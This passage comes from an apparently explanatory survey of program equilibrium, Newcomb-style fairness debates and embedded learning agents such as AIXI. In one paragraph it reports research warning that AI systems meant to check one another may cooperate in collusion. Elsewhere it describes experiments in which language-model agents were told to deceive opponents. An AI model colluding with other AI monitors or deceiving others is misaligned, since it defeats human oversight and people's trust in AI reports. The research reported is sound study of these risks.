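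It may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that simulate their opponents. Two programs that always simulate each other never finish, but Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019) avoids this by having a small probability ε of cooperating immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

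When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1, after 1/ε programs on average. The last program cooperates, and each one above it copies that action, so both players always cooperate. Against one of these programs, DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and otherwise 1, for an average of 1 + 2ε. If ε is 0.01, DefectBot averages 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating, and the program averages 0.99 against it. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot.

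A simulation-based program treats two opponents alike if they act alike in the matches it simulates, whether or not anyone can prove that they do. Oesterheld's program simulates only the current match, so it cooperates with CooperateBot. To exploit CooperateBot as PrudentBot does, a program would also have to simulate its opponent's match against DefectBot.

With three players, the simulations may never end if ε is small, because each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, so every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a random sequence that all the programs can read. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation remain, and each simulated program receives a shortened copy, so it has fewer levels left. With this shared randomness, simulation-based programs can reach any payoffs the players could produce, including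 by coordinating their randomisation, provided every player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Without it, they provably can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's result allows.

### Knowing only part of the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only partial information about each other, as probabilities for which program the opponent is. Suppose both players can always switch to a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent's response then stays fixed while the action changes, as in a model that embeds an action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in this case, equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so both players defect.

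In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, each program cooperates if it is sufficiently confident that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. They measure transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. When programs required 80 percent confidence and learned about opponents' behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50 percent confidence, the threshold was 0.14. The researchers see this as a warning about AI systems meant to check one another, since cooperation between them could mean collusion.

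### Language models that submit programs

Language models can write and read such programs without formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a practical form of program equilibrium that uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested how well models understand strategies written in Python. Its benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model must predict whether a program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84 percent when every name was scrambled. Newer models may do better, but even a good score would not provide FairBot's guarantee, which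 depends on never "proving" that a defector cooperates. The test also covers only an opponent that always cooperates, whereas PrudentBot must know what a program does against DefectBot.

In a separate experiment, two Kimi-K2 agents wrote programs that played each other. In each of a run's ten stages, both agents submitted a Python program that received the opponent's code, and the programs played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before the next stage, the agents could read each other's previous program and revise their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, and also used a second game in which players collect coins on a grid.

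All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative ones, which the others exploited only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate competition between the types. Either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the plain payoff maximisers always took over in the coin game.

The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied increasingly on the history of play, like Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for Tat can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without reading any code, so these results don't show that the models cooperated because they could read each other's programs. A one-shot game would be a better test because a program would have no earlier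 moves to copy.

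## Whether it is fair to reward the procedure and not the act

A program that does badly against CliqueBot because its text contains an extra comment has not made a bad decision. Philosophers who recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem give a similar explanation for why people who take their advice leave with only $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for irrational choices, irrational people will get rich, but this does not make their choices rational. David Lewis likewise argued in 1981 that people who take both boxes never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had already left their second box empty.

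James Joyce, another defender of causal decision theory (CDT), imagines a conversation between Irene, who takes one box, and Rachel, who takes both. Rachel admits that she would be richer if she were like Irene. But she says she envies Irene's options, not her choice, since the most Rachel could get from the boxes in front of her was $1,000.

This reply assumes that taking one box is irrational, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. But it shows that a theory's followers can do badly without choosing badly, if the environment rewards agents for how they decide. Anyone who uses results as evidence for or against a theory therefore has to say which environments are a fair test.

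### Paying for a choice or for a way of choosing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, accepts that some predictors are unfair but denies that the one in Newcomb's problem is. Suppose a predictor pays only agents that always pick whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. An agent that picks the same option after careful calculation gets nothing. No choice would earn it the money, so its loss is not evidence of how well it chooses. Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason for taking it, so an agent that calculates can make the same choice as one that goes by the alphabet and earn as much.

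Yudkowsky defines two classes of problem by the mechanism that computes the outcome:

- In an *action-determined* problem, the mechanism refers to nothing about the agent except actions it has already taken.
- In a *decision-determined* problem, the mechanism may also refer to what the agent chooses in any decision it faces during the problem, even before it has made that choice.

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because its mechanism uses the agent's choice once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. A decision-determined problem is extensional if it involves only one decision and no chance.

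Yudkowsky argues that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on action-determined problems. For decision-determined problems, he describes an agent called Gloria, who knows what reward agents receive for making each choice and makes the best one. No agent outperforms Gloria as long as she has this knowledge. But she can't have it in an "evil" problem that rewards agents for acting differently from her, because if she knew which choice was rewarded, she would make it, and it would no longer be rewarded.

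The definitions concern mechanisms because past results can mislead. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people with a certain gene would be ill for only a day if they took vaccine B, but none of them has ever taken it. Everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took B was ill for a month, so from past results only the choice seems to matter. The problem is not decision-determined, because the mechanism also depends on the gene. A predictor that is right nine times in ten may pay different amounts to people who make the same choice, but that problem is still decision-determined because they all have the same chance of each payout.

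Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails the test. In a footnote, he says that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin, so someone who takes one box because of a coin toss does worse than someone who takes the same box after deliberation.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill describes a related case in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only the player's nationality. This predictor may be right more often than not, but a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and an English person who takes one gets nothing. MacAskill thinks that many realistic predictors would work without running anything like the player's decision procedure, and that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He reports that Demski suggested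 accepting that one should take both boxes in such cases. That seems right, since a player can't change nationality by choosing differently.

### Choices that an agent never gets to make

Yudkowsky uses Derek Parfit's hitchhiker to answer the objection that paying people for predicted choices is artificial. The hitchhiker is stranded in a desert and can't lie convincingly. A selfish driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue him, but only if she expects him to pay her $100 once they reach town. If he would refuse to pay once he was safe, she leaves him in the desert. She only wants to tell people who will pay from people who won't, so she isn't rewarding irrationality.

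Strictly speaking, though, this problem isn't decision-determined either. Yudkowsky's definition covers only decisions the agent actually faces, and a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches town. The same is true of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. These problems count as fair only if the outcome is allowed to depend on the agent's policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

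Yudkowsky and Soares later used a similar condition to defend functional decision theory (FDT), which evaluates the possible outputs of a decision procedure wherever that procedure occurs. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes a draft he refereed for a journal, which specifies "actual and counterfactual" behaviour. That wording clearly includes the hitchhiker's problem and the transparent boxes.

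Yudkowsky and Soares add that Newcomb's predictor rewards an agent for predictably taking one box, whatever the agent's reason. Predictability matters here because a predictor that relies on PA proofs pays the constant agent but not the consistency agent, although both take one box. Whether such a predictor is fair depends on whether fairness requires equal pay for equal acts or only for provably equal acts, and the informal condition doesn't specify which.

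### The argument from better results

The argument for FDT has four premises:

1. The better decision theory is the one whose followers get more utility.
2. The comparison should include only fair problems.
3. Newcomb's problem and similar problems are fair.
4. In fair problems, followers of FDT get at least as much as followers of rival theories, and sometimes more.

Schwarz objects to the first premise because success depends on how we measure it. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT nevertheless recommends refusing, because blackmailers who can predict their victims tend to avoid people who would refuse. FDT's followers may do better overall if we also count the blackmail they avoid.

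A commenter replied that if the blackmailer never errs, nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat, so Schwarz's comparison includes an impossible case. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is very reliable but not infallible. He granted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thought a better test was to compare theories across many decision problems, regardless of how agents came to face them. He admitted he couldn't prove this to someone who disagrees.

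MacAskill's example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the choice of measure much starker. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. She left a note saying so. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never face another predictor. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

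MacAskill considers this absurd. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent certain of each action's outcome should take the action that brings the most utility. An agent that sees the bomb should therefore pay the $100.

Bomb is fair in the sense that the outcome depends only on what the agent does and would do. Across all encounters, agents who take Left whatever the note says do better than agents who always take Right, because they die only once in a trillion trillion encounters, while the others pay $100 every time. Taking Left is better on average unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But among agents who have already found a bomb in Left, those who take Right do better.

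In a reply to MacAskill, Demski defends the average over all encounters. He says that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that we should evaluate agents on how well they handle the whole process. The description of Bomb includes a predictor who might have predicted otherwise, so encounters with a different prediction count too. For Demski, the best policy has the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, its beliefs before it observes anything.

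MacAskill had objected to this standard with an example about sandwiches. Someone expects to prefer avocado to hummus, but after tasting both finds the opposite. Their prior favours avocado, but they should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the prior is for evaluating whole policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better than "always choose avocado". This answers the sandwich example but not Guaranteed Payoffs, because in Bomb the best policy requires an act that the agent knows will kill it.

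MacAskill also distinguishes a standard for right acts from a procedure for making decisions. A chess player wins by checkmate but does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Likewise, a supporter of CDT can say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. If the argument from results is about which procedure to have, it doesn't contradict CDT's advice about acts. The best procedure would also depend on the world. In a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake, almost any other theory would be a better choice.

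The restriction to fair problems is meant to exclude such worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory does best everywhere, since a mind reader could pay a million dollars to followers of any theory. But Schwarz doubts that one can define fairness without favouring FDT. If an outcome "depends on" the agent's behaviour when the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, he says, evidential decision theory (EDT), which values an act by what it indicates, will often do better than FDT. If "depends on" refers instead to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, supporters of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. When a defender of FDT asked what would happen if someone punished agents for using CDT, one person who takes both boxes replied that this already happens in Newcomb's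 problem.

The definitions that compare agents avoid Schwarz's dilemma. One can check whether a problem is extensional by substituting different agents, without a theory of what would have happened otherwise. Newcomb's problem passes this check if the predictor runs the agent. A supporter of CDT can accept this and still deny that the comparison shows which act is rational, so the definitions support the third premise but not the first.

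It also causes trouble for the fourth premise, because "evil" problems can be extensional. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent named Fiona. They consider this game unfair to Fiona, who always loses it, and would rather compare her result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent. They admit they have no general way to translate a problem aimed at one theory into an equivalent problem aimed at another. If fairness means that only the action matters, the fourth premise is false unless someone finds such a translation.

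In a more elaborate counterexample from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a follower of CDT in his position has none and is happier. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts FDT's recommendation and thinks agents who "win" would have children. As in Bomb, the disagreement is over whether to count only people who already exist, or also those who would never have existed under another policy.

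*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, posted in July 2026, describes the debate as an impasse in which each side refuses to give up its intuitions. It notes that many people think the two sides are trying to do different things.

### Endorsement, blue eyes and unfairness at second hand

The forum user orthonormal set out to define fairness precisely. A fair environment is easy to define as a function from actions to payoffs, but other players may respond to more than the agent's action. Because of this, orthonormal tested possible definitions on several cases.

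In one case, a predictor fills the second box if it expects the player to consciously endorse taking one box, even if the player then misunderstands the instructions and takes both. orthonormal calls this unfair, because two players who take the same boxes can get different amounts.

A definition of fairness has to use acts that the agent can actually choose. Otherwise, a sufficiently detailed description could turn any reward for a way of deciding into a reward for an act, for instance by counting "taking one box while endorsing it" and "taking one box without endorsing it" as different acts. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) illustrates the problem with someone who is rewarded for closing their eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. If "closing your eyes" counts as an option, it may seem worth choosing, because this person would most likely close their eyes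 by accident, but nobody can decide to do something unintentionally.

The next cases are Prisoner's Dilemmas. BlueEyedBot tries to cooperate by Löb's theorem, as FairBot does, but only with opponents who have blue eyes. MetaBlueEyedBot also tries to cooperate this way, but only with opponents who predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot, and it never checks their eyes.

Suppose two copies of FairBot differ only in eye colour, which every program can read. The blue-eyed copy and BlueEyedBot cooperate with each other. MetaBlueEyedBot can prove this, so it cooperates with the blue-eyed copy, and both get 2. BlueEyedBot defects against the brown-eyed copy, so that copy defects in return. MetaBlueEyedBot therefore defects against the brown-eyed copy, and both get 1. The two copies get different payoffs from MetaBlueEyedBot because of their eye colour, although its choice depends only on how they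 behave.

PrudentBot has the same structure, since it checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot. orthonormal nevertheless wants to call PrudentBot fair and MetaBlueEyedBot unfair. Neither of the simpler definitions manages this:

| Problem | Decision-determined | Uses only behaviour, in any situation | orthonormal's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor runs the agent | Yes | Yes | Fair |
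| Predictor pays for endorsing one box | No | No | Unfair |
| Game against PrudentBot | No | Yes | Fair |
| Game against BlueEyedBot | No | No | Unfair |
| Game against MetaBlueEyedBot | No | Yes | Unfair |

Yudkowsky's definition of fairness excludes PrudentBot because PrudentBot's opponent never plays DefectBot. The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" seems to exclude it too, and Yudkowsky and Soares say a problem can be unfair because it punishes an agent for rational behaviour in a different problem. If a fair problem may depend on the agent's behaviour in every situation, PrudentBot qualifies, but so does MetaBlueEyedBot.

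Slepnev took a narrower view of fairness in 2010. He counted Newcomb's problem as fair but not the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because every method he knew for cooperating seemed to require inspecting how the opponent thinks. FairBot partly addresses this concern, since it needs only a proof of what its opponent does. But whether such a proof exists can depend on how the opponent reaches its decision.

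### A recursive definition

orthonormal's proposal separates PrudentBot from MetaBlueEyedBot by requiring every other player to be fair, along with every additional agent those players consider. It has four parts:

1. A *fair environment* F takes a list of actions, one for each player, and returns a list of payoffs, possibly with some randomness.
2. An *agent* takes a fair environment and the list of agents playing in it, including itself, and returns a probability for each of its available actions.
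3. An agent is *fair* if those probabilities depend only on its beliefs about how a finite collection of agents will behave in fair environments. Any of these agents that are not in the original problem must themselves be fair.
4. A *fair problem* is a fair environment with one designated player, in which all the other agents are fair.

In Newcomb's problem, we can treat the predictor as a second player who either fills the box or leaves it empty. It bases its action on what it expects the designated player to do, so it is fair. It is still fair if it makes a random error one time in a hundred.

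DefectBot is fair because it ignores its opponents, so PrudentBot may consider how others would treat DefectBot. BlueEyedBot is unfair because it responds to eye colour. MetaBlueEyedBot is also unfair, because it considers an unfair agent that isn't in the original problem.

orthonormal admits several gaps. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a reasonable belief, so one could build BlueEyedBot's prejudice into its beliefs, for example by making it certain that brown-eyed opponents will defect. It would then defect against them while passing as fair. orthonormal also hopes that a group of agents who form beliefs about each other will always have exactly one consistent set of strategies, but has not shown this. The definition may need further restrictions on environments, or a default action in each one.

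The definition is also circular, because whether an agent is fair depends on whether other agents are. orthonormal suggests giving each agent a rank, such as the largest number of environments it can consider when making a decision, and allowing it to bring in only agents of lower rank. The chain of agents would then end, but the rule might exclude interesting agents that make sense.

Finally, orthonormal is unsure whether the definition excludes every version of MetaBlueEyedBot, and there is reason to doubt that it does. A questionnaire is a fair environment if its payoffs depend only on the answers. Suppose it asks players whether they endorse taking one box, or what colour their eyes are. A predictor could pay players according to how it expects them to answer, which is a belief about their behaviour in a fair environment. If players answer honestly, the predictor is in effect rewarding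 endorsement or eye colour.

A problem can be evil but fair under orthonormal's definition, though one reader thought orthonormal was trying to define "unfair" as "evil". An evil problem can consist of a payoff function and another player that copies what some decision theory would do. If that theory bases its choices on the beliefs the definition allows, the problem seems to count as fair, and the theory's followers still lose. The definition therefore does not save the claim that FDT never loses in a fair problem.

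### Ready for anything

Another reader questioned whether fairness should matter to an agent. A thought experiment stipulates the agent's situation, but a real agent has to work that out, and the stipulation doesn't change its prior. On this view, an updateless agent should prepare for every observation it might make, giving more weight to the situations it cares about more. It has no reason to treat an observation differently because it comes from a "fair" problem.

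This seems right as advice to an agent. An agent that often meets BlueEyedBot and can buy blue contact lenses should consider buying them, since calling BlueEyedBot unfair won't increase its utility. Schwarz similarly points out that an engineer who expects someone to punish FDT agents should not build one. But the engineer would be learning about the punisher, not about how well FDT agents choose. Fairness matters only when we judge a theory by how well its followers do.

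### Judging from outside and deciding within

*Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* distinguishes two uses of a decision theory. In the external view, someone outside the problem uses the theory to assess agents inside it, who need not follow the theory. In the embedded view, the agent inside the problem follows the theory and knows that it does. It therefore uses the theory both to evaluate its options and as evidence about what it and similar agents will do.

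The smoking lesion problem shows the difference. It assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if everyone follows EDT and faces the same choice, they all choose alike unless the options are tied, so the lesion can't affect who smokes and the problem is inconsistent. Someone outside can still use EDT to assess a population of people who choose in other ways.

The argument from better results compares what different agents earn, which is the external view. Lewis and Rachel take the embedded view, in which the agent's type and the contents of the boxes are already settled. A single theory can give opposite advice from the two views, as Soares and Fallenstein show with another blackmail case. A researcher has a computer virus that will cost an AI system at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. Releasing the virus also puts the researcher's own money at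 risk, so the researcher releases it only if the system is sure to pay. Beforehand, CDT recommends building a system that refuses to pay, because that system will never face the threat. But once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself cannot always combine the two views by becoming the agent it would have chosen to build. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who obtained a copy of the agent's original code before the agent could change it, and who uses the copy to predict whether the agent will pay. According to CDT, nothing the agent does now can affect what the copy does, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher predicts from the copy that the agent will pay and releases the virus, and the agent pays. Someone comparing different agents from outside would change the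 original code as well, and would find that an agent whose original code leads it to refuse never receives the threat.

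## Learning agents that treat their own actions as part of the world

The agents discussed so far knew the problem they faced, because they could read the universe's code or someone had described the predictor to them. A learning agent has to work out from experience how its environment responds. Its designer decides which environments it can consider, and whether any of them contain the agent itself.

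Reinforcement learning is the usual model of learning agents. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Policies here respond to the whole history and may involve chance. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

### AIXI and the environments it leaves out

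Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment that assigns a probability to the next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. AIXI averages these environments with weights of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program for the environment. After each percept, it shifts weight towards the environments that gave that percept a high probability. It doesn't update on its own actions, because its hypotheses make no predictions about them.

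AIXI's hypotheses embed actions. Two agents with the same policy have the same expected reward in each hypothesized environment, and what an agent would have done after some other history makes no difference to the reward it receives.

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. They are all *lower semicomputable*, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall. AIXI's average over them is lower semicomputable too, but its choice of action is not. To choose, AIXI must compare the expected rewards of different actions, and no stage of the calculation settles which is larger, because the estimates can still rise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that an environment in which another AIXI makes moves is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses.

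The gap matters because AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only if the mixture gives the true environment positive weight, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. Two AIXI agents that play against each other have no such guarantee.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work. If one player adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. The other player's hypotheses may not include this new policy, and adding it can change that player's policy in turn. The set of hypotheses must therefore already contain the agents that reason with it.

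Reflective oracles make this possible. An agent that consults a halting oracle is harder to compute than the programs it asks about, because a halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs. With a reflective oracle, the agent can ask about programs that may consult the same oracle, such as whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than one half. The oracle avoids contradictions like the one behind G() by answering at random in borderline cases. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor used such an oracle to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include environments that contain other agents of its kind.

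In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit. They think its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. The agent also still treats its actions as inputs, so when it faces a copy of itself, it may not take its own action as evidence about what the copy will do.

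### The agent on the tape, and the state behind the action

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring embedded much more than the action in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, so its whole computation is embedded. The machine can read those bits and reward two agents with the same policy differently. It can also overwrite them, so the agent may not keep any policy for long. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to cover every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

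A more modest model comes from Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They call a model dualistic if the environment knows nothing about the agent except its actions, and physicalistic if the agent is part of the environment. Their physicalistic model has a hidden state *s*, which contains facts about the agent that the agent can't observe. The hidden state can affect both the action *a* and the percept *e*:

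P(*s*, *a*, *e*) = P(*s*) · P(*a* | *s*) · P(*e* | *s*, *a*)

To compare actions, the agent needs a probability for each percept given each action. A dualistic model supplies these probabilities directly. In the physicalistic model, they depend on the probability of each hidden state, which the two main decision theories calculate differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses P(*s* | *a*), treating the action as evidence about the hidden state, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses P(*s*) whatever the action.

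Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the smoking lesion problem. A parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose half of all people have the parasite, and 80 percent of them pet the kitten, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite costs 10. An EDT agent values petting at 1 − 8 = −7 and not petting at −2, so it leaves the kitten alone. A CDT agent puts the chance of infection at one half either way, so it values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, and it pets the kitten.

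Each theory turns the model into a function of the action, but the two functions differ, as *f* and E do in Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that neither theory accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

Everitt and colleagues think that such problems are common, for instance when employers judge whether someone is trustworthy. If the stakes are high enough, the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. With the usual amounts in Newcomb's problem, EDT takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

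In this model, agents with the same policy need not receive the same reward. For example, two agents may both follow the policy of petting every kitten but receive different rewards because only one has the parasite.

When an agent acts repeatedly, EDT splits into two versions. One updates only on the agent's next action, while the other updates on its whole policy. CDT has a single version, since it updates on neither. The two versions of EDT differ in Parfit's hitchhiker. If the hitchhiker updates on his whole policy, his plan to pay in town is evidence that the driver will rescue him. He doesn't treat the plan as evidence if he updates only on his next action. Once he is in town, neither version gives him a reason to pay, because he already knows the driver rescued him.

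Both versions of EDT also fail for actions with probability zero, so Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to leave some uncertainty about its actions. They assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic and accept that the model will be inaccurate on this point.

### When rewards depend on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues embed the policy. In their *Newcomblike decision processes*, the reward and the next state depend on the current state, the action taken and the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions). Agents with the same policy therefore have the same expected reward, but agents that take the same action under different policies may not.

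Self-driving cars are one of their examples. Suppose a company tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving may look better. But if the company then makes all its cars drive carefully, people learn they can cut them off. Careful driving becomes slower and loses some of its safety benefit.

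Newcomb's problem becomes a process with one state. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, taking one box earns 10*p* on average and taking both earns 5 + 10*p*. The policy as a whole earns

*p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*,

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10.

Many learning algorithms are *value-based*, meaning they estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In this problem, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, whatever *p* is. A learner that keeps trying both actions discovers this and comes to take both boxes, so its reward falls to 5. Its estimates are accurate, but it compares actions with the policy held fixed, just as E compared choices with the prediction held fixed.

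Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a learner's estimates become accurate and its probability of choosing the best-looking action approaches 1, its policy can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that never takes an action when another would be better for an agent with that same policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually find the better action and switch to it. Some philosophers hold that rational decisions must be ratifiable, but the best policy here, always taking one box, is not ratifiable.

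There may also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent with the same policy, and each receives 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because an agent that switches to *a* while its opponent still chooses *b* receives nothing. A learner can therefore settle on *b* and receive 1 each time, although a policy of always choosing *a* would give it 2.

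A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects the agent to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action it estimates to be best, except when it occasionally explores, so it never mixes the two equally and can't converge.

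Learners that shift more gradually between actions often converge if they reduce their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which these learners also fail to converge. In another experiment, ε-greedy agents played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a win earned 1 and a loss cost 10. They kept cycling between the three actions, and the cycles grew longer.

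The result about ratifiable policies depends on the learner continuing to explore. If it stops trying to take both boxes, its estimate for that action can stay too low. The theorem then no longer rules out a policy of always taking one box, so the learner may earn more because of its inaccurate estimate. A less accidental solution is to estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners usually converge to the best policy they consider, but say it remains to be seen how practical the approach is.

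*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further by letting the environment run copies of the agent on invented histories. One of its environments, IgnoreRewards, uses a copy to compute how the agent would have acted if every reward so far had been zero. The real agent may never encounter such a history, so the environment can treat two agents differently even if they behave identically on every history they encounter. This can't happen if the agents would behave identically on every possible history.

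### One distribution for actions and percepts

The obvious way to let AIXI treat its actions as evidence is to use hypotheses that predict them. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. Again, simpler hypotheses have more weight. After each of its own actions, the agent shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the action better, then predicts the next percept with the new weights. It therefore follows the version of EDT that updates on the next action.

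Joint AIXI is still not among its own hypotheses, although they now contain something that behaves like an agent. It chooses its actions by maximising reward instead of drawing them from its own predictions, which is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. No standard theorem guarantees that it will learn from a history that includes such actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

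Learning can provably fail even in an extremely simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and the reward equals its choice. For some sequences of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks to zero.

AIXI's mixture can't fail in this way because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which always predicts the reward correctly. The mixture therefore gives the true sequence of rewards at least the starting weight of that hypothesis, which is positive. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis must predict the actions too, so one that predicts rewards perfectly can still lose weight to others that predict the actions better.

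Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that if these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor does learn the copying environment, along with every other deterministic environment in AIXI's class. The original mixture's mistake is therefore that it keeps assigning probability to the history ending before the next reward, not to the wrong reward.

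Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave in practice, since it may never choose the sequences that cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter also leave open whether rescaling works in environments that involve chance. They mention another mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses but reweights them only by their percept predictions. This mixture includes hypotheses suited to both CDT and EDT but evaluates them by CDT's standards. It avoids the failure in the copying environment.

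In joint AIXI, only the agent's beliefs embed its actions. The real environments that Wyeth and Hutter consider still receive only those actions, so agents with the same policy have the same expected reward.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues, a group at Google that includes Hutter, also use joint predictions, but they look for hypotheses that can include the agent. They define a *universe* as a probability distribution over entire histories. Given the history so far, it gives the probability of the agent's next action and the probability of the next percept after that action. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has a prior over universes and updates it on both its own actions and its percepts.

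The agent averages the universes to get a model of itself and a model of its environment. Its *embedded best response* is the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. If every universe is deterministic, an action only rules out the universes in which the agent does something else. The agent then chooses the action for which the expected reward across the remaining universes is highest. Slepnev's agent likewise "controls" a universe whose code already determines its output.

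Two conditions support this reasoning:

- *Grain of uncertainty*: the agent gives every possible history a positive probability, so it can condition on any action.
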